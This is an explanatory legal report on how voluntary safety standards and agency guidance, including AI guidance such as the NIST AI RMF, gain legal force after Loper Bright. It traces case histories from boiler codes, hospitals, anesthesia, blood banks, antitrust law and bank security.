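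An agency's reading of a statute now has little binding force on a trial judge, as a dispute over junk faxes shows. A chiropractic practice sued the healthcare company McKesson under a telephone statute that sets damages of at least $500 for each unlawful fax. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission issued an order stating that the statute did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge thought the order bound him, and the claim shrank to 12 faxes and $6,000. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025). It held that, unless Congress has provided otherwise, a trial judge must interpret the statute independently, with "appropriate respect" for the agency's view. Informal guidance about AI has less legal force than a formal order, so it does not bind a trial judge either.

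### What the lower courts have done

Judges had cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times by the end of 2024. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) examines decisions from the first six months: 10 from the Supreme Court, 111 from federal appeals courts, 121 from federal trial courts that discussed the case seriously, and 28 from state courts. Lower federal courts struck down new regulations almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. Craig thinks many of the regulations would have failed under *Chevron* too.

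*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026), a later report for the Center for Progressive Reform, shows where agencies win. It sorts 91 lower court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* by how the judges resolved them. A case counts as a win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the agency's action for another reason.

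| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an earlier decision made under *Chevron* | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Found that Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Chose the best reading, using *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
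| **All cases** | **91** | **52** | **57%** |

Agencies won about 77 percent of the time under *Chevron* and 56 percent under *Skidmore*, according to a 2017 study of appeals courts that Goodwin and Holm cite. The overall rate has therefore fallen to about the old *Skidmore* level. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret, because a judge who disagrees with an agency has reason to call the statute clear, and a judge who agrees may find a grant of discretion. Even so, an agency should point to any words in the statute that give it discretion.

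*Skidmore* made no visible difference in these cases. Jacobi and Mickel found a result more favorable to agencies, which won 22 (73 percent) of the 30 federal cases they reviewed from the first seven months that discussed *Skidmore* by name. This sample probably favors agencies, because judges have a reason to cite *Skidmore* when an agency has persuaded them but can leave it out when it has not. Goodwin and Holm also counted decisions that used the factors without naming *Skidmore*, and they found a few judges who used the factors against an agency that had changed its position.

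Appeals courts disagree about whether judges must consider *Skidmore*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025), the Fourth Circuit threw out a trial court's decision because the judge had not asked how persuasive the agency's reading was. The Ninth Circuit adopted an immigration board's reading of a deportation law without explaining why it was the best one, and two law professors urged the full court to correct that omission. *A year after Loper Bright* (Gluck, October 2025) reports that judges on the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have divided over whether *Skidmore* survives. In the Sixth Circuit, one panel held in 2024 that *Loper Bright* does not require judges to look to an agency's view. Weeks later, another judge on the court wrote separately that "with *Chevron* now scuttled, *Skidmore* has taken on new life."

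The sharpest argument against *Skidmore* has come from the Fifth Circuit, where Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod reasoned that if the agency's reading is the best one, the court would adopt it without deference, and if it is not, it should not persuade anybody. The court still applied *Skidmore* and ruled for the Labor Department. Her argument works if a judge can find the best reading before looking at the agency's. But a judge who is unsure can reasonably treat a careful, long-held agency view as evidence of which reading is best, much as a jury treats an expert's opinion. The Supreme Court seems to have done something close to this. In several cases in the year after *Loper Bright*, Gluck found, the justices interpreted the statute for themselves and then noted that the agency had long read it the same way, without citing *Skidmore*.

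An agency may also have to ask the court for *Skidmore* weight. Jacobi and Mickel describe a 2024 case in which the judge did not consider *Skidmore* because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did not argue it. But the Ninth Circuit has applied *Skidmore* without a request from the government.

*Loper Bright* does not control how state courts read state law. Craig found that Hawaii's Supreme Court condemned the decision, while courts in states that had already abandoned deference tended to approve of it. California's courts use a test from a 1998 state decision that is much like *Skidmore*, and they would presumably apply it in a dispute over guidance on the state's own AI laws.

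### How the EEOC's testing guidelines gained legal force

The EEOC was a young agency in the 1960s, and Congress had not given it power to issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination. Its staff tried to talk employers out of using aptitude tests that screened out Black applicants. After one effort failed, they decided that employers would not stop until the commission published an official statement of what the law required. Title VII allowed employers to use professionally developed ability tests, and the commission issued guidelines interpreting this to cover only job-related tests.

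The question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company had confined Black employees at a North Carolina power plant to the lowest-paid department, and it required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for better jobs. Neither requirement had been shown to be related to doing those jobs well. The Court ruled that an employer could violate Title VII without intending to discriminate, and that a requirement that kept Black workers out had to be related to the job. It wrote that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was "entitled to great deference." Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, later noted that others had called *Griggs* a "sleeper," according to Garrow (2014).

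A Supreme Court precedent now backed the guidelines, and every lower court had to follow it. The Court went into more detail in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper company had hired an expert to show that its tests predicted good work. The Court compared his study with the EEOC's instructions for such studies and found it defective, although the commission had written those instructions without following the procedure for a binding regulation.

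The next year, in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Court gave much less weight to a different EEOC guideline, on pregnancy and disability benefits. It wrote that the guideline did not earn "high marks" under *Skidmore*, because the EEOC had issued it eight years after Congress passed Title VII and it contradicted the agency's earlier position.

In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted a common version, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These include the **four-fifths rule**, a rough test for whether a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. If AI software passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Because that is below 80 percent, agencies will generally treat it as evidence of a disadvantage, and the employer then has to show that the software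 selects for something the job requires. In 2023 the EEOC published advice applying the rule to hiring algorithms, but removed it from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

The federal government is now moving to withdraw the guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that their approach is inconsistent with Title VII, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a law firm's account. The federal personnel office then dropped references to them from its own hiring rules, effective July 31. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive parts of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. By October, the commission had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised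 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It is unclear whether the EEOC met its November date. It had already voted on October 8 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

Even if the withdrawal is complete, the rule from *Griggs* will survive because courts adopted it and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Under that provision, an employer must show that a practice with a discriminatory effect is job-related and necessary to the business. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the provision is one of the few existing tools for holding employers to account when AI screening goes wrong. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such software. Applicants could still sue,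 but they would lose an official standard for measuring the harm and judging the employer's defense.

Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation, even if a court later rejects it. The protection ends for future conduct when the commission withdraws the document. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), another law firm's account, warns employers that they can no longer rely on the commission's 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action as a defense. *Loper Bright* doesn't affect this defense because Congress itself gave the guidance legal effect.

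### Could AI guidance follow the same path?

An agency's reading of a statute could still prevail in a case like *Griggs*, although the justices would be unlikely to say it deserves "great deference." Even in 1971, the Court did not rely on the EEOC's authority alone. It wrote that the statute and its history supported the commission's reading, which gave "good reason" to follow the guidelines, and a judge could reason in much the same way today.

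A court ruling that accepts an agency's view might also last longer after *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, an agency could sometimes replace a court's reading of an ambiguous statute with its own. Now the court's reading stands unless a higher court or the legislature changes it. If an appeals court accepted an agency's view that an old statute covers AI hiring software, a later administration could withdraw the guidance but not the ruling.

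AI guidance is poorly placed to earn that acceptance, though. Most of the statutes that agencies apply to AI are decades old, so guidance about AI can't date from when Congress passed them. Agencies have also reversed themselves from one administration to the next, which weakens either side's claim to consistency. An agency that now said the 1978 approach had always been unlawful would have the same problem. Guidance would carry more weight if it explained how hiring software works and why it produces the pattern it does, because judges are more likely to trust agencies on technical facts.

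### Why the NIST framework is a different matter

The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* did not reduce the AI RMF's legal authority. The decision concerns judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes, and NIST interprets no statute in its framework. When a jury hears about the framework in a negligence case, through an expert and under the rules of evidence, it is deciding how a careful developer behaves. That process has never required a judge to defer to NIST.

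So if the patient from the earlier example sues Larkfield for skipping an outside test, *Loper Bright* gives Larkfield no new objection. Larkfield could still argue that the recommendation is unsound, irrelevant or too vague. The patient has no new argument either, since *Skidmore* weight would not oblige the jury to follow NIST.

The same document can raise both questions. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices advises makers on when they need the agency's permission to change their software, which is a matter of law, and on how to test the change. If a device later injures someone, a judge would weigh the legal advice under *Skidmore*, while a jury could consider the testing advice as evidence of reasonable care.

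The AI RMF could also enter a dispute over a statute through another agency. For example, an agency that enforces a law requiring "reasonable" safeguards might announce that companies can comply by following the framework. Because NIST would not have interpreted the statute itself, the judge would weigh the enforcing agency's reading, which NIST's expertise might make more persuasive.

### Agencies that apply old law to AI

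The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 statute that now bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress lets the FTC use a slow procedure to issue regulations defining particular practices as unfair or deceptive. In issuing such a regulation, the FTC would have a strong claim to the kind of discretion that *Loper Bright* protects. Its policy statements and its advice to businesses on AI do not go through that procedure, so a judge will give them weight only if they are persuasive, as they sometimes are. Jacobi and Mickel include *FTC v. Tapestry*, a 2024 case over a merger between handbag makers, among the decisions that gave an agency's view *Skidmore* weight. Guidance can also serve as notice by showing that a company could have foreseen what the law required, as FTC advice on data security did in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015).

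A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the FTC Act applies to AI, including when the act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. A judge hearing a challenge to such a state law would decide independently whether the act overrides it, whatever view the commission took.

The FDA has more direct power, because a maker needs its permission to sell many medical devices. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a maker's planned software changes in advance. A company that ignores the FDA's guidance on these plans may wait longer for approval or fail to get it, however much weight a court would give the guidance. Much of the practical force of guidance comes from companies' dependence on agencies rather than from judges.

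An agency that used an old statute to regulate frontier AI as a whole would also face the **major questions doctrine**, under which courts require Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency a decision of vast economic and political significance. Gluck points out that this doctrine limits even broad words such as "reasonable."

### How the Justice Department treats guidance

The Justice Department brings many of the federal government's cases, and its policy on citing guidance has changed with each recent administration. In January 2018 Associate Attorney General Rachel Brand barred lawyers in civil enforcement cases from treating a company's failure to follow guidance as proof that it had broken the law. They could still use guidance that restated a legal requirement to show that the company knew about it. Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew this policy in July 2021 and let department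 lawyers rely on guidance when lawful and appropriate. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's memo and reinstated a 2017 ban on using guidance as a substitute for regulation. This still seems to be the department's position, so its lawyers are unlikely to argue that an AI company broke federal law just by not following guidance.

The policy does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can still cite federal guidance. The ruling in *McLaughlin* covers private lawsuits as well as government ones, so an injured person can ask a judge to respect an agency's reading of a statute even when the Justice Department would not rely on it.

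## Which safety standards became binding in the past, and how?

Expert testimony and *Skidmore* weight give a voluntary document some influence in one dispute at a time. Some older safety standards gained much more force, usually within a few years of a disaster or lawsuit.

### Boilers

On the morning of March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). The four-story building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators found a crack in a lap seam, where two overlapping steel plates are riveted together. An inspection the previous December had found nothing wrong. A judge cleared the company after concluding that nobody could have discovered the defect.

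No rule required owners to replace the thousands of similar boilers in use. After a second fatal explosion, at a shoe factory in Lynn in December 1906, a new governor demanded action. The state formed a Board of Boiler Rules and in 1907 passed an act on operating and inspecting boilers, although manufacturers complained of needless interference. The board's first rules filled three pages and limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds of pressure per square inch, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

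Other states then wrote their own rules, and a manufacturer had to satisfy each of them. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an organization of state inspectors, reports that one boiler carried 22 state stamps. A uniform code would save manufacturers money, and in 1911 ASME's president, who ran a boiler company, proposed one. According to ASME, the chairman of the drafting committee had served on the Massachusetts board.

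The society published the code in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. Its main rule was a formula:

maximum pressure = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the solid plate's strength, R is the boiler's inside radius, and F is a safety factor of at least five for a new boiler. A boiler six feet across, about the size of the one in Brockton, might be made of half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and have a seam 80 percent as strong as the plate. The formula would allow it a pressure of (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (36 × 5), or about 122 pounds per square inch. The code also prohibited lap seams along the length of any boiler shell more than 36 inches across, which would have ruled out the Brockton boiler.

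An inspector could check a boiler against the ASME code with a tape measure and the steelmaker's figures, which made the code easy to turn into law. By October 1916, ASME was forming a committee of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to, according to its *Standards and Certification Chronology*. In California, the Industrial Accident Commission issued boiler safety orders under a power the legislature had given it, according to Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*. In December 1919, the chief inspectors of several jurisdictions founded the National Board to enforce the code uniformly. Its founder wanted "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." Today 49 states have adopted parts of the code by law, according to ASME.

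A state usually makes a safety standard binding through incorporation by reference, meaning that its law names the outside document instead of copying it. A draft in the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Regulation Filing and Publication* "adopts by reference" the 1998 edition of ASME's rules for power boilers, with the 1999 additions, but leaves out one method of calculating how much steam a safety valve can release. The board chose both the edition and the exception, and a later edition would have no force in Massachusetts until the board adopted it.

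Once a state adopts ASME's boiler code, an inspector can reject a boiler that has never hurt anyone. An injured worker in most states can also argue negligence per se, which was unavailable while the code was only advisory. Judges had little to do with making the code binding, and the one judge who examined the Brockton explosion found nobody at fault.

### Hospitals

Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old college football player, broke his leg in a game in November 1960. The doctor on call at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled and darkened, then became cold and numb. The doctor cut the cast open in stages over three days. After almost two weeks, Darling's family moved him to a larger hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee.

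The doctor settled and Darling sued the hospital, which argued that a hospital doesn't practice medicine and need only be as careful as other hospitals in the area. Darling's lawyers used the state's licensing regulations, the hospital's own bylaws and the *Standards for Hospital Accreditation* to show that a hospital was expected to supervise patient care and to call in other doctors when a case went badly. The Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, a private body, had first published the *Standards* in 1953, and accreditation was voluntary. The jury found for Darling, and the judgment against the hospital was $110,000.

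In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. It treated the hospital accreditation standards, the state licensing regulations and the hospital's own bylaws much like evidence of custom. They helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but they did not settle how much care the law required. The court followed *The T.J. Hooper* in refusing to let local custom decide the case.

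The duty the court recognized matters more than the weight it gave to accreditation standards. Before *Darling*, hospitals could often leave responsibility for treatment to the doctor. The court ruled that the jury could find the hospital itself at fault, either because its nurses failed to check the patient's leg often enough and raise the alarm, or because it never required a second opinion. The court concluded from the documents in evidence that hospitals already accepted this kind of responsibility. A plaintiff could use a frontier safety framework in the same way, to show that AI developers accept responsibility for what others do with their models.

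In the same year, the statute that created Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, gave hospitals a financial reason to be accredited. It treated accredited hospitals as meeting most of its conditions for payment. A hospital could still go without accreditation, but it then had to satisfy government inspectors before Medicare would pay it.

### Anesthesia

In the early 1980s, anesthesia accounted for a share of malpractice payments several times larger than anesthesiologists' share of doctors. Patients were dying or suffering brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they had stopped getting oxygen. The insurer that covered Harvard's hospitals wanted fewer of these claims, and in 1985 the anesthesia department at Harvard Medical School adopted mandatory monitoring standards for its nine teaching hospitals. An anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist had to stay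 in the room throughout the operation. Staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, display the heart's electrical activity continuously, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit came apart.

Eichhorn and colleagues published the standards in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 1986. Two months later the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar national standards. The ASA standards allowed an anesthesiologist to waive some requirements in unusual circumstances, but recommended writing the reason in the patient's record.

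In November 1987, a 36-year-old woman suffered severe brain damage during routine surgery at the Washington Hospital Center. Her family argued that the breathing tube had gone into her esophagus instead of her windpipe, and that a carbon dioxide monitor would have revealed the mistake. The ASA standards at the time only "encouraged" the use of these monitors. Her lawyers presented the standards, the Harvard article and an expert who named other hospitals that had bought the monitors. They also had a purchase request from the hospital's head of anesthesia, who had warned that without the monitors the hospital would fall below the national standard of care. The jury awarded about $4.6 million. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), the District of Columbia's highest court held that this evidence was enough to support the finding of negligence.

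The hospital lost because it lacked equipment that its profession recommended but did not require. Its own request for the equipment probably hurt its case as much as the published standards did. By then, following the standards was becoming a normal condition of practice. Some insurers gave discounts to anesthesiologists who used the new monitors, and New York and New Jersey wrote monitoring rules into their hospital regulations around 1989. The ASA made pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mandatory from 1990.

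It is harder to say how much safer the standards made patients. *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury Through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989) reports 10 serious accidents in 757,000 operations on fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals before the standards, or about 1 in 76,000, and 1 in 244,000 afterward. With so few accidents, luck could explain the drop. If the risk had stayed the same, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in the later period.

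*Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney et al., 2006) examined malpractice claims from 1975 to 2000. The share involving death or permanent brain damage fell throughout the period, starting before the standards existed, and the decline did not seem related to the spread of the new monitors. Better drugs, training and equipment were arriving at the same time. These changes could also explain why, according to a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* report, anesthesiologists were paying about a third less for malpractice insurance than in 1985, after inflation. The standards became binding before anyone had strong evidence that they worked, because they were cheap to follow and the reason for them was obvious.

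### Clinical practice guidelines

Anesthesia is an exception in medicine. Professional societies and government agencies have written thousands of guidelines on how to treat particular conditions, but most have had little effect in court. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 claims from two malpractice insurers and found that guidelines played a part in only 17, or less than 7 percent. The guideline counted against the doctor in 12 of these and helped the doctor in 4.

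Claim files understate the influence of guidelines, since a lawyer may read a guideline and decide not to sue. In the same study's survey of malpractice lawyers, roughly a quarter said that a guideline had influenced a decision to settle, and about as many said the same of a decision to turn a case down. A companion study by Hyams, Shapiro and Brennan (1996) examined published court decisions from 1980 to 1994 and found 37 that involved guidelines. The side relying on the guideline succeeded in 28 of them, and that side was the patient in 22 cases and the doctor in 6.

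Ransom and colleagues (2003), in *Reduced Medicolegal Risk by Compliance With Obstetric Clinical Pathways*, found a stronger connection. They compared 290 deliveries that led to malpractice claims with 262 that did not, using one health system's written procedures for childbirth. Staff had departed from the procedures in 43 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second, so the odds of a claim were nearly six times as high when staff had departed from them. However, a bad delivery can cause both a departure and a lawsuit, and a hospital's own procedures are easier to apply than a national guideline. A later Oregon study is relevant to whether following guidelines should protect doctors by law.

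Guidelines have a weak record because they often conflict, most leave room for the doctor's judgment, and many carry a disclaimer that they do not set a legal standard. An expert can therefore usually explain why a doctor reasonably departed from one. It is much harder to justify not taking a patient's blood pressure for twenty minutes during anesthesia. The AI RMF reads more like a clinical guideline, while a rule requiring an outside team to test every new model before release would be closer to the anesthesia standards.

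### Can the people who write a standard be sued?

A standard that others rely on can create liability for its author. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. A test for HIV was not yet available, but blood banks could have tested instead for signs of hepatitis, which many donors with HIV also had. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), a private body that set standards for blood banks and accredited them, had opposed requiring this test. Snyder sued the AABB, although it had never handled the blood.

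In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the association owed patients a duty of care because blood banks and regulators relied on its standards, patients could not protect themselves, and by 1984 there was serious evidence that blood could transmit AIDS. The court wrote that the association had "sought and cultivated" its responsibility for the safety of blood. The jury had assigned the association 30 percent of the fault, which came to $405,000 in damages.

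Other courts have been reluctant to follow. In 1999, a California appeals court ruled in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* that the same association owed no duty to a child infected by a transfusion. Judges elsewhere have dismissed claims against organizations that write fire codes and construction standards, often because those organizations could not make anyone comply. But in 1990, Alabama's Supreme Court allowed a suit against a swimming pool trade association over its diving standards.

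Control seems to matter most in these cases. An AI industry body that certified its members and advised them against a safety test would look a lot like the AABB. One that only published suggestions would have a good chance of getting a lawsuit dismissed. NIST is better protected than either, because the federal government generally cannot be held liable for its employees' policy judgments.

### When a safety standard shuts out a competitor

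Competitors write most technical standards together, and the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff who wins a suit under the Act recovers three times its losses.

The leading case grew out of the boiler code. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, after a short delay. In 1971 it won a customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME about devices with a delay. The chairman prepared the answer, which went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the letter to customers, and Hydrolevel's business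 collapsed.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable, six to three, for its volunteers' scheme, although the society had gained nothing from it. Customers believed a misleading letter about the society's code because it came from ASME, and 46 states had by then adopted the code. The Court called the society "in reality an extragovernmental agency." The code's legal force made the letter so damaging, and so a standards body faces more risk from its own volunteers once legislatures adopt its work.

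Congress reduced this risk in 2004 for standards bodies that notify the government of their activities, by limiting the damages they can owe to the actual loss. The companies that take part are not protected.

### The lawsuit over "pacing the frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should coordinate to slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in San Francisco. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the suit makes a single claim under the Sherman Act and seeks triple damages and a court order against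 the alleged agreement.

Price-fixing plaintiffs usually need leaked emails or an informant. However, Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence proves the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

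The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Under their theory, each company's own safety policy is lawful, and so is a statute that requires the same precautions.

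The plaintiffs' claim of harm is weaker. They argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements, so charging the same price for slower improvement is an overcharge. But they concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop. The companies can also argue that agreeing with an essay did not bind them to do anything in particular.

Under antitrust law, courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most industry standards under the **rule of reason**, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Safety may not count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because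 the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. A shared testing method is easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development, since it can help customers compare products.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves AI companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The current administration is unlikely to grant the companies an exemption. It dismissed their request as an attempt to keep out rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI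 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The companies' responses to the complaint were due in mid-October, and the judge scheduled a first conference for December 23. There seems to have been no ruling as of early December 2026. The suit puts AI developers in an awkward position because a precaution carries more weight in negligence cases when most of the industry adopts it. Each developer can adopt a precaution after seeing others do so, but if they agree in advance to adopt it together, they may have to defend the agreement.

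### How the cases compare

The last column uses the four degrees of binding force from the Larkfield example.

| Standard | Route | Years taken | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code (1915) | States adopted it by statute or regulation | About 1 to the first adoptions, and 11 from the Brockton explosion | Duty enforceable in itself, and usually negligence per se after an injury |
| Hospital accreditation standards (1953) | Jury verdict, upheld in *Darling* (1965) | 12 | Evidence |
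| Anesthesia monitoring standards (1986) | Adoption by the profession, pressure from insurers, then a jury verdict upheld in 1990 | 4 | Evidence, though hard to rebut in practice |
| Clinical practice guidelines | Expert testimony, case by case | No decisive event | Evidence, and seldom used |
| AI companies' call to "pace the frontier" (2026) | None so far | Subscribers sued within a week to stop it | None |

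## What happened to voluntary security and web standards?

Standards for computer security and web design are closer to AI standards than those for boilers or anesthesia are, because they tell organizations how to build and run software. Judges have dealt with four of them for long enough that we can compare the results: bank regulators' advice on online logins, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's security requirements for government contractors, and an industry body's guidelines for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Both NIST standards predate its AI RMF by years.

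### Bank logins

In October 2005 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal bank regulators agree on common standards, published guidance on how banks should check the identity of online customers. A bank can check something the customer knows, such as a password, something she has, such as a bank card, or something she is, such as a fingerprint. The regulators considered any one of these checks inadequate on its own when a customer was sending money to other people. They expected banks to improve their systems by the end of 2006 but let them choose the technology. The guidance was not a regulation and gave customers no right to sue.

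In February 2007 a thief used Marsha Shames-Yeakel's username and password to draw $26,500 from her and her husband's home equity credit line at Citizens Financial Bank. The money went through Hawaii to a bank in Austria, which refused to return it. Citizens billed the couple for the loss, reported them to credit bureaus as delinquent and threatened to foreclose on their home. The couple sued Citizens for negligence, among other claims.

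In *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank* (2009), a couple suing their bank produced security guidance from federal bank regulators (the FFIEC). The bank's expert testified that its security was reasonable, but a bank vice president admitted that only a username and password had protected the couple's account. Citizens was giving customers devices that generate changing passcodes, but the couple did not have one yet. The federal trial judge in Illinois let the claim go to trial, ruling that a jury could find the bank careless because of its apparent delay in meeting the regulators' standards. The guidance was therefore evidence of a breach of duty, as a private safety code would have been, though the judge did not decide whether the bank had actually been careless.

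Larger thefts from business accounts come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. The bank normally bears the loss from a payment the customer did not authorize. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable," and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable and must consider what similar banks generally use. As a result, the FFIEC guidance influenced these decisions more directly than it does negligence cases.

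Patco Construction, a small builder in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll, which had never exceeded $36,634.74. In May 2009 thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send six payments totaling $588,851.26 from Patco's account. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, and Patco lost the remaining $345,444.43.

The bank had bought its security system to comply with the guidance. The software gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, and asked the customer's security questions if the score went above 750 or the payment exceeded a set amount. In June 2008 the bank lowered that amount from $100,000 to $1. Patco's staff then had to type the answers every time they made a payment, which gave malicious software that records keystrokes many more chances to capture them. Patco's normal risk scores ranged from 10 to 214. The first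 fraudulent payment scored 790, but the system only asked the security questions, which the thieves could answer, and nobody at the bank was reading the risk reports.

The trial judge ruled for the bank, noting that its technology followed the guidance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court of Appeals Ruling May Broaden Bank Liability* (2012). The First Circuit reversed in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), holding that the bank's failures "taken as a whole" made its security commercially unreasonable. The bank had increased the risk for customers who made frequent large payments, but neither checked suspicious payments nor told the customer about them. By then, other banks in New England were using passcode devices or having staff review unusual payments.

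Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), another law firm's summary, emphasizes that the bank lost even though its chosen technology fully complied with the guidance. The technology did comply, but the regulators had also told banks to adjust their security as threats changed. The bank knew that thieves were using keystroke-recording software and had already had at least two frauds that it thought might involve such software.

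The First Circuit sent the case back rather than ordering the bank to pay, because Patco might have had obligations of its own. It suggested that the two sides settle, and the bank later refunded Patco's loss with interest. The court also dismissed Patco's negligence claim, because Article 4A already defined how careful the bank and its customer had to be.

Two years later, the guidance helped a bank win in court. In March 2010 a thief had sent $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for people buying and selling property. BancorpSouth had offered Choice a system called dual control, in which a second employee has to approve each payment. Choice declined and signed a waiver. Four months before the theft, it asked the bank about blocking foreign transfers. The bank again recommended dual control, and Choice declined, saying that one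 person was often alone in the office.

Choice's lawyers argued that BancorpSouth fell short of the guidance because both of its options relied on passwords, according to Krebs on Security (2014), a news site about computer crime. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit used the guidance as its "primary authority" on the security banks generally provided. BancorpSouth met the 2005 recommendations by requiring a password and a recognized computer. The court accepted that this might no longer have been enough by 2010, when thieves could imitate a customer's computer, but dual control dealt with the new threat. Choice had turned down dual control, so it had to bear the loss.

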